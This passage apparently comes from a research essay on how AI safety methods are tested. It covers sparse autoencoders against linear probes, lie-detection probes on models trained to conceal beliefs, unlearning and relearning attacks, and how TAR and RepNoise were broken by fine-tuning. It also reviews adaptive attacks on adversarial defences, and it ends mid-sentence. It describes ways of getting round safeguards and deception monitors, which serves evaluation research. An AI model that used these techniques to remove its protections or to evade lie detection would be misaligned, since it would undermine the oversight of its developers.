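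Still, the commenter is right to doubt that the result shows much about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage, and the DeepMind team became less sure that a perfect SAE should win. The commenter proposed testing this better by predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. "Schmarmful" intent should be the more useful concept for that task. This is a good objection by the standards set out earlier, because it names an experiment that SAEs could fail.

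There is also evidence that discovery was part of the original appeal of SAEs. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied to the DeepMind post by listing his earlier statements, including one from April 2024 that even a poor understanding of a model's thinking might already be enough for safety applications. Some of his evidence was private correspondence, which outsiders can't check. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should now change their minds.

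The use Marks had in mind doesn't quite fit either of Peng and colleagues' two categories. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. The researcher knows gender is the problem but has no examples labelled by gender, so can't train a probe for it. An SAE may already have gender features that the researcher can find by their descriptions and switch off. Marks admitted that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder ones. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise often, since anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into labelling.

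### Do SAEs win at discovery?

The best evidence that Peng and colleagues offer comes from work led by Rajiv Movva, one of their co-authors. Movva's team wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling, asking a language model directly, or skipping the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. SAEs did beat baselines at discovery here, although the researchers who ran the comparison were promoting the method.

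Peng and colleagues' other main example is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model finished the first line, before it wrote the word, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning ahead. The discovery is striking, but they don't say whether anyone tried to find it with a simpler method.

While looking for features that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind noticed that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team wasn't sure it would have caught the flaw otherwise. It cleaned up such differences before comparing the methods. This probably helped the linear probe as well, so part of that baseline's near-perfect score may be due to the technique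 it outperformed.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes and then tried to reproduce them without SAEs. One feature led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another showed that ChatGPT texts in a dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human texts did. In both cases ordinary logistic regression pointed to the same fault. But the researchers ran it after they had found the faults with the SAE, and a known fault is easier to find. They also grant that SAEs have a practical advantage, since descriptions of their features are already online, and that an SAE can separate several patterns where one probe finds only the strongest. A fairer comparison would give two groups the same unfamiliar, faulty datasets, one group with SAEs and the other with ordinary probes,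 and count the faults each group finds in an afternoon.

A more basic worry is that features can look meaningful even when the model doesn't use them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs scored slightly lower than fully trained ones on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with the best single feature for a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher (0.73 against 0.72) on changing one fact in a model, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

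These restricted SAEs were less random than they sound. The rule let each direction drift until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any concept, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But at one setting, the completely frozen version matched the trained one on single-feature probing, with both scoring 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

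They also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known concepts, some common and some rare, and checked how many each SAE found. Three of the four SAE designs reproduced the activations fairly well but found only 7–9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, and 99.9% when all the concepts were equally common.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, show how much such results depend on the set-up. In their version, with equally common concepts, TopK's dictionary had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true one when there were about 3,000 concepts, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. They also address the problem that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn quite different dictionaries, which matters directly for discovery. They drop the encoder, the part of an SAE that estimates in one step how active each feature is, and instead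 calculate the best values afresh for every input. This recovered the true concepts almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, and on real models it made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE designs. It may well rescue the idea behind SAEs, but an autoencoder without an encoder is a different technique, so its success doesn't vindicate the SAEs that earlier studies used.

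These doubts matter much less in Movva's kind of work. If a feature leads a researcher to guess that headlines about protests get more clicks, anyone can test the guess on new headlines without the SAE, and a guess that passes is just as good if it was lucky. The doubts matter more to a safety researcher who wants to know what a model is thinking, because a feature that the model doesn't use would give a false picture of it. The case for using SAEs for discovery is therefore stronger for texts than for models, where researchers need intervention experiments like the ones on the rhyming model to check that the model uses a feature.

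### When the ordinary probe fails

Linear probes did best in these comparisons, but they have also had failures. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs performed badly when prompts were much longer than those in training, and built new ones that handle the longer prompts. The most disputed failures are in detecting lies. A popular design from Apollo Research trains a linear probe on the activations of a model told to be honest or deceptive. It did very well in its original tests but badly in several later ones. Researchers have blamed the poor results on the training data, the choice of tokens and the tests themselves.

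Natarajan and colleagues tested the choice of tokens and layer with 2,000 probes. The choice of tokens accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%, compared with 70.6% for the instructions used in training. A repeat on a much larger Llama model gave similar results. They tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of Gemma, so someone who probes an early layer may still be making a serious mistake. But "you averaged over the wrong tokens" is a weak objection to most failures of this design.

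The objection "you trained it with the wrong instructions" is stronger, though less so than the most dramatic figures suggest. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. But Natarajan and colleagues picked those instructions after seeing the results. When they chose one set of instructions in advance, using separate examples, the average AUC over ten datasets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset afterwards would have given 0.797. A user who knows what kind of lie to expect may get part of that extra gain, and Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on artificial data support this.

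In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), changing the training data fixed one failure but not another. Probes with an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average back to about 0.98 on styles the probe had never seen. This fix is convincing because it works on new cases. But the probes also failed to carry over from one subject area to another, which Kumar attributes to how the model represents deception rather than to a poor choice of layer.

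Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute raised a different objection, that many of the models in earlier tests may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or repeat it by reflex, and in either case there is no lie for a probe to find. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. So the researchers trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman. It translates the user's sentences into French with feminine endings but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

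They then tried three methods: the Apollo probe, a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, and a new probe of their own that reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?". The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
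|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The objection to the old tests was sound, but the probes still performed poorly once the fault was corrected. The new test was probably fairly easy, too, because it could include only lies that had already appeared in the model's reasoning. However, the Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 suggests that a badly placed threshold made its results look worse than necessary. More varied training instructions, taken from Natarajan and colleagues, didn't fix the probe and slightly lowered its median accuracy on prompted lies.

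Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the drop came from the kind of lie or from the training. They prompted an untrained model with the secret about the user's gender and an instruction to deny it. The Apollo probe was still close to chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. Their own probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it struggles only when the lie comes from training.

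They also found an implementation fault in the original Apollo study, on the other side of the dispute. The study reported catching at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest answers, but its code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

Scores well below 0.5 have attracted their own explanation. They can suggest that a model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the choice of training examples can produce the same score. In a simple game, a model knows a secret, which is either 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true answer from the answer that the game requires, because with allies they are always the same.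 With rivals they are always opposite, so for any such probe

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$$

On a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Adding conversations with rivals to the training data raised the AUC for the truth to 1.000, so the information was already in the model when the first probe failed.

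Jayabahu doesn't claim that earlier failures arose this way. The game is also an easy case, since the prompt states the secret and the probe may be reading a copy of it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped. It also needed examples of the model lying, labeled with the true answers. A company watching for a model's first lie has no such examples.

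## Unlearning: is the fault in the method or in the test?

In Jayabahu's game, the first probe missed a secret that was in the model all along. Critics of unlearning suspect that tests can miss dangerous knowledge in the same way. After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about bioweapons, but it often does well again after a little more training, so the critics conclude that unlearning had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

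Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had gone through unlearning answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After researchers retrained it on a handful of examples from the harmless retain set, its accuracy rose to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar recovery in another model, whose score on the forget set was 78.90 originally and 78.21 after retraining. Only retraining restored the knowledge; rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak and putting worked examples in the prompt all failed.

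But training also teaches models new knowledge, so Feng and colleagues object that some of these tests re-teach what the model had lost. Their implementation objection is unusual because they aren't defending any particular unlearning method.

### How a test can put knowledge in

To find out what retraining teaches, Feng and colleagues used a model that couldn't have been trained on the answers. Phi-1.5, a small language model, came out before TOFU, a dataset of invented facts about 200 fictitious authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author shouldn't help with another. This shows that the model learned something about the questions rather than the authors, but only if all ten questions about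 each author were kept on the same side of the split.

WMDP has such shortcuts too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A retrained model that learned only to do this would appear to have recovered about half of its lost knowledge.

Some testers leave the weights alone and instead use a computer search to find a string of gibberish that improves the model's answers when placed before each question. One such string, 100 tokens long, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information the string could hold with the information in that many correct answers. The model had about 32,000 possible tokens, and the test had just under 1,300 questions with four options each:

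$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

The string was long enough, in principle, to contain the answers, but that is a weak reason to think it did. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the other questions.

Feng and colleagues backed the calculation with an experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to search for a string. When they gave the string to the original Llama, which had never seen the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had made this model unlearn anything, so a rise of this size can happen without an attack undoing unlearning. They prefer the explanation that the string brought in new knowledge, but it may instead have drawn out biology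 that the model already knew, or triggered a shortcut like picking long answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Their evidence on question format is stronger. A tester can take a model's answer to be the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability, or can read what the model writes. With the gibberish string in place, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% by written answer. A model that picks the right letter but can't write the answer is little help to a would-be terrorist. Retraining showed a similar pattern. The retrained models came close to their old accuracy when scored by letter, but the recovery was much less complete when Feng and colleagues scored the probability of each answer's full text, particularly for models that had unlearned by a method called NPO.

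The test format can even reverse a method's measured effect. In one comparison, the researchers counted a success when a short enough prompt could produce the right answer. When the model only had to rate the correct letter above every other token, NPO greatly reduced the success rate. When the model had to write the answer out, NPO tended to raise the success rate above the original model's. Someone who ran only one of these tests would have reported a clear result and might have been wrong about whether NPO raised or lowered the success rate.

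The format of the retraining data also matters. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from ordinary documents, and retrained each on both kinds of text. Knowledge tended to return with fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. Similarly, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the overlooked cause of such relearning.

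Feng and colleagues propose two principles: testers should add as little information as possible, and they should test a model in the ways that people will use it. They suggest giving attackers a declared "injection budget" and reporting how much knowledge leaks in each of several formats. They also recommend memorisation tests, which can show that unlearning has failed, if the model still recites a forbidden text from a short enough prompt, but can't show that it has succeeded. They concede that nobody has a good way to measure injected information, which makes the budget hard to enforce, and that they studied only a few methods on academic benchmarks. Their results prove that the flaws exist, but not that they are large in most studies.

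### The same lessons for a model that never knew

Counting bits is unnecessary if the tester has a second model that never had the knowledge. The tester gives both models the same retraining. Whatever the second model gains must come from the retraining, including any shortcuts it teaches, and only the extra gain in the first model can count as recovery. If $U(t)$ is the score of the unlearned model after an amount $t$ of retraining, and $N(t)$ is the score of the model that never knew, then

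$$\text{recovered}(t) = \big[U(t) - U(0)\big] - \big[N(t) - N(0)\big]$$

Suppose an unlearned model and a model that never saw the forbidden texts both score 26% before retraining. If retraining raises the unlearned model to 58% and the other to 34%, then 8 points of the unlearned model's gain are new learning and 24 are recovered knowledge. If both reach 58%, retraining has recovered nothing. With enough retraining, both models will learn the texts, and the difference will vanish even if one had a head start. Testers should therefore compare scores throughout retraining, not only at the end.

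In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied this control to the most favourable case for an unlearning method. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle did. They found the same result with models trained to forget multiplication and division.

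Here the retraining data openly taught the forbidden subject, which breaks Feng and colleagues' first principle. But the oracle was retrained on the same data, so the data can't explain the difference. A badly tuned attack can't explain it either, because the pattern held at every learning rate Lee and colleagues tried. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle, and it relearned about as slowly as the oracle did. The head start must therefore have come from something in the bilingual model's weights that imitation training had left untouched.

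That experiment also suggested a repair. Lee and colleagues took models that had unlearned by three standard methods and trained fresh models to imitate them. The fresh models relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. A variant that needs less computing partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and then retrains it to imitate the unscrambled version. At its strongest setting, it matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the variant slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by nearly five points. That test had no oracle because nobody outside Google can retrain Gemma without the biology data.

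O'Brien and colleagues ran the control on a larger scale. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. They applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on forbidden texts, to one of the ordinary models. They then retrained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The protection from circuit breaking soon wore off, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. The circuit-broken model could hardly have learned about bioweapons from the articles when the filtered models didn't, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place.

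They had also removed shortcuts in advance by discarding every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. As a second check, they scored the probability of each answer's text without showing the model the other options. Three of them had also worked on the paper by Feng and colleagues two months earlier, which may be why the test avoids many of the faults described there.

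One of their failed experiments shows why the control is worth the effort. They trained the filtered models on documents full of false statements about dangerous biology, hoping to protect them further. False documents can't teach correct facts, yet the models' scores on the biology questions often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training on biological text helped the models exploit shortcuts that remained in the test after cleaning. If they had seen the same rise in an unlearned model, with no filtered model for comparison, they could easily have reported that the knowledge had come back.

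The filtered models also help answer the worry about re-teaching. They resisted up to 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over ten times as much retraining as the existing safeguards withstood. If a model that never learned the subject picks it up this slowly even from text about it, an unlearned model that recovers the knowledge after a few harmless examples probably didn't learn it from those examples. The comparison is imperfect because filtering removed 8–9% of all documents, some of them surely harmless, and an unlearned model trained on those documents might learn faster for that reason alone.

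Other studies routinely include the control. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that have unlearned a category with ones that never saw it. On a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the model that never saw the category, but results differed sharply between datasets, and each figure comes from a single run. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) use the control to evaluate measures of unlearning, including how those measures respond to retraining. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests whether 20 measures can distinguish 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, which a measure must be able to do before it can be used to evaluate an unlearning method.

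Most studies use indirect measures because retraining a modern language model from scratch just for comparison costs too much. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it infeasible. *BLUR* (2025) offers a cheaper substitute, with retraining data that don't contain the answers to the test questions and come in three grades of relevance to the removed topic. This rules out teaching the answers directly, but not the shortcuts that the false documents exposed. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so others can now run the full control at that size without paying for the training.

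The objection therefore holds against some tests but not against the general claim. Multiple-choice scores based only on the answer letter, and searches for prompt strings that elicit the answer, are poor evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. But when researchers have added a control model that never learned the material, standard unlearning methods have mostly still looked shallow.

### Two safeguards on their developers' terms

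The RepNoise and TAR papers both claim that their safeguards survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reports that attackers could not remove TAR's protection even after thousands of steps of retraining. The RepNoise paper reports that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

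Qi and colleagues defeated both methods by changing only the order of the training data, which left the developers little to object to. When they kept RepNoise's fixed data order, they reproduced the published result exactly. This positive control showed that they could run the code correctly. With shuffling on, the published figures for both methods still fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers' results were real but favorable by chance.

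A developer could complain that nobody should judge a method by the worst of five runs. In most research that would be fair, since picking the most extreme result is a good way to be wrong. An attacker, however, can run the same attack five times and keep the best model. If each attempt has a one in five chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

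Five runs are too few to estimate how often an attack succeeds. They are enough to refute a claim that it doesn't.

The developers also could not say that the attacks were out of bounds. The attacks stayed within Tamirisa and colleagues' own threat model, which allows an attacker thousands of steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues also checked with both teams that they had implemented the methods correctly. They then repeated the attacks with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own, and these attacks generally broke both safeguards more consistently, as one would expect if the developers' code had been hiding a weakness in the attack.

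Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR results were averaged. The original paper tested 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on one approach with the same data. Only two used the kind of retraining that the developers' own results had already shown to do the most damage. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 65%. The average is about 28%, which looks like a near-perfect defence, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

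Qi and colleagues' boldest inference is that neither TAR nor RepNoise removes the knowledge at all. They retrained the TAR model on only its own retain set, and most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions came back. Retraining the RepNoise model on a small number of harmless examples similarly restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. They argue that text without the forbidden information can't restore knowledge that is gone. Feng and colleagues attack this kind of reasoning, and Qi and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the information. O'Brien and colleagues' later experiment with the encyclopedia makes the inference more believable, though it used different models and different text. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR instead makes retraining unstable at the start, which wrecks the attacker's model in some runs and not in others. That would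 explain why the order of the data mattered so much.

Other teams have found RepNoise weak in their own set-ups. Lee and colleagues report that it deteriorated badly under stronger retraining in their language and arithmetic tests. Tamirisa and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that after retraining, 74.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a RepNoise model, compared with 72.5% against a model with only ordinary refusal training. The two started from different base models, so the comparison is rough. In RepNoise's favour, it does little harm to the model. *Representation Noising* (2024), the original paper, reports that the score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 0.46 to 0.45.

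### The second checkpoint

Qi and colleagues had finished testing TAR's first checkpoint when its developers released the second. The developers announced it on 14 October 2024 on *tamper-resistance* (2024), the public page for their code, and wrote, "Please use this model for evaluations, thanks!" Qi and colleagues made the second checkpoint their default and also reported results for the first where the difference mattered.

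The second checkpoint, trained on a cleaned retain set, closed the chat-format loophole but garbled its answers to harmless biology questions. To measure the damage, Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions and scored how natural the answers were by their perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model rates as less probable. They also ran a set of standard tests:

| Test | No defence | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
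|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of answers on harmless biology (lower is better) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench; lower is better) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

Gibberish doesn't explain all of the safety gain, since the second checkpoint reasons and programs better than the first and complies with fewer harmful requests. But both checkpoints are badly damaged. The developers had measured the damage mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which TAR loses about ten points. A model can choose the right letter and still be unable to finish a sum, so Feng and colleagues' complaint about question format also applies to this defence.

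The developers' fuller reply, in an appendix to an updated version of their paper, is candid in some respects. Tamirisa and colleagues confirm the contamination and the effect of data order, which Qi and colleagues had found. They explain that a piece of standard software had been overriding their random seeds, so they had tested TAR against attacks that presented data in orders already used to train it.

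After the bug was fixed, they reran each attack three times. TAR's accuracy on the biosecurity questions after an attack averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% to 66.0% for four other methods. So they can still say that TAR resists these attacks better than those methods do, subject to the objection about averages. They now say that its protection is consistent for hundreds of steps of retraining and varies beyond that, but they still claim protection "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" in the updated paper's abstract.

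### When a new version is a fair correction

Developers should be free to fix their mistakes, and a critic who insists on testing a withdrawn version learns little about the method. But if a developer answers every failure with a new version, no negative result can ever count against the method. The history of TAR's second checkpoint suggests how to tell these cases apart.

Much of that history supports the developers. They identified a specific fault that others could verify, contaminated data, and announced it before the critical paper came out. They say they retrained with the same method and settings, so the new model differs from the old one only in the corrected data, and its success on the chat-format test can be credited to that correction. If they had also changed the training method, the model size and the test, the result would have been a new technique under an old name. It might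 have been better, but its success wouldn't show that the old one worked.

The correction also has to leave the original claim unchanged, and the record on this is mixed. Moving from thousands of steps to hundreds narrows the claim. This is honest when the developers state it openly, and it is the kind of narrowing that Qi and colleagues ask for. But it concedes the negative result rather than overturning it, because the failures that Qi and colleagues found fall within the original threat model. A reader who sees only the abstract won't know about this concession.

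A new version should then go through every test that the old one did, plus some that nobody had in mind when training it. The chat-format test alone would have made the second checkpoint look like a complete repair. Qi and colleagues found the garbled biology only because they looked for side effects. Tamirisa and colleagues describe an earlier round of repairs with a better result. One type of attack had broken a previous version of TAR, bringing accuracy back to 58.7%, so they added a short form of that attack to the training. Accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7%, and the average over all their attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. A repair that helps against more than the attack it was made for is better evidence of an improved method, even if the one attack accounts for some of the fall in the average.

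Critics also lose some patience with each new version. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, describing it as compute-intensive and delicate, and cited Qi and colleagues and one other study for its weaknesses. That was a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it means a third checkpoint would probably need stronger evidence than the second to get the same attention.

A company that finds a fault in its own fraud probe can replace it overnight, but Tamirisa and colleagues point out that nobody can "unrelease" a model once its weights are public. Better data can't fix the copies people already have. Anyone who downloaded the first TAR checkpoint can keep it and still get bioweapons answers from it by changing the format of the question. The second checkpoint is the right one for judging the method, but the first still poses a risk.

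## Jailbreak defences: who has to show what?

Qi and colleagues ran each attack on RepNoise only five times, and a single success was enough to refute the developers' claim. The claim that a defence resists attackers covers every attacker in the threat model, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet. A claim such as "steering makes this model politer" is about typical cases, so one failure in five attempts would hardly count against it.

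Suppose an attacker $a$ succeeds on a share $s(a)$ of harmful requests, and $T$ is the set of attackers the threat model covers. A developer who promises that attackers will succeed on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of requests is claiming that

$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \le \varepsilon$$

One attacker in $T$ with a higher success rate refutes this claim, even if a hundred others failed. Those failures can't prove it, because the next attacker may do better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry between a critic, who needs only one way past a defence, and a defender, who must show that no attack can succeed.

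Random testing doesn't help the defender much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. The chance that a million random tests would reveal the failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001$$

An attacker, however, looks for the failure on purpose.

A clumsy tester therefore makes steering look worse than it is but makes a defence look better, because clumsy attacks fail. When an attack succeeds, the attacker's lack of skill can't explain the result. Suppose the company from the earlier example sells its fraud probe as a defence and claims that fraudsters who can only type messages will get at most 5 requests in 100 past it. An outside team gets 30 in 100 past. The company can't sensibly reply that the team lacked experience, but it can ask whether the team attacked the probe as the company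 built it, whether the attackers only typed messages, and whether all 30 answers would have helped a fraudster.

Carlini and colleagues side with defenders on the second of these points. They tell critics to stay within the defenders' stated threat model, and say that an attack outside it may be useful research but "is not a break of the defense". In return, defenders have to state a threat model, because a claim without one is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

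### When critics say "you tested it wrong"

For years before anyone worried about jailbreaks, critics of defences for image classifiers had told developers, as Qi and colleagues later did, that their test attacks were too weak. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model misread it, often so slightly that people see no difference. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, against such images. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences held even against attackers with full access to the model.

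Seven of the nine defences had the same flaw. Standard attacks look for a damaging change by following the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output. These seven defences made the gradients useless for that search, but the damaging changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get past the seven defences, and succeeded completely against six and partially against one, within each paper's threat model.

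The other two used adversarial training, training a model on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. One still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues said their experiments did not invalidate its developers' claims. This makes their other results more believable, because it shows a defence could pass their tests.

They also listed signs that a defender's attack is faulty. For example, an attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, something is wrong with it. A defender can run this test as a positive control before publishing.

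Carlini and colleagues then said that defenders must test their own work with *adaptive* evaluations, in which the tester designs attacks against that particular defence, assuming that the attacker knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations but hadn't taken them far enough. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each attack has to be carefully tuned to the defence it targets.

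A defender might fairly complain that this means the testing is never finished. "You should have attacked it harder" is as hard to refute as "the technique takes experience". The complaint doesn't apply to critics such as Tramèr and colleagues, who supply the harder attack and show that it works. A critic who says only that the tests were weak has shown that the defender's claim lacks support, but not that it is false.

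The same pattern has recurred in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), researchers from several laboratories, found most of 12 published defences far weaker than their developers had first reported. They write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A mathematical proof can cover every attack within a stated limit. Some image defences come with one, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guarantees typically cover only some of the changes that are too small for people to notice. It adds that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

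### A critic's bug

Defenders sometimes win one of these arguments. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed an image classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a network, made at several resolutions. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) reported an attack that cut the classifier's accuracy to almost zero. The usual threat model in this field lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

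In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes getting inconsistent results when he tried to reproduce the attack. He then read the critics' code and found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, with each round's 8-step limit measured from the previous round's image instead of the original. A pixel could therefore move by as much as 160 steps, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Zhang agreed by email, and Tramèr, the senior critic, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake".

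Fort identified a specific fault that anyone with the code could check, and showed that the reported attack was outside the threat model. But the original claim still didn't hold up. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort, fixed the bug and repeated the test with the defenders' official code. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, where blind guessing would score 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 48% to 14%. The team also tested the original evaluation by planting failures that a competent attack should find. The attack used in that evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time.

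Fort conceded "some vulnerability" but had two further objections. One was that the critics first tested a weak version of the defence, taken from a quick public demonstration. On a stronger version, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that respected the limit. He has a fair point about whether the critics attacked the defence as specified, and the weaker version may explain some of the difference between his figure and their 14%. But his own figure is also far below 48%, unless "more than 20%" means a great deal more.

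Fort also objected to the scoring. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the classifier, a house classified as a road and a sea classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly made the same mistakes. Fort argues that such images shouldn't count as successful attacks, because the change altered what the picture looks like. He could be right about those two, but two images are weak evidence of how often this happens. A better test would take a random sample of successful attacks and ask people who hadn't seen the classifier's answers to name each picture in their own words.

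### A defence with four versions

The exchange over Sabre, an image defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, went much worse for the defenders. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, reported cutting the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some of their results were impossible. In one, the model was over 92% accurate against an attacker who could change every pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

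The developers replied that this was sound in theory, but that no attack method was guaranteed to find such a change. The reply concedes more than they seem to have intended. A grey picture is easy to make, so a test that can't find one is using a faulty attack. Carlini traced the fault to a bug in the developers' own evaluation code. The developers accepted that his attack worked, then released three changed versions in turn:

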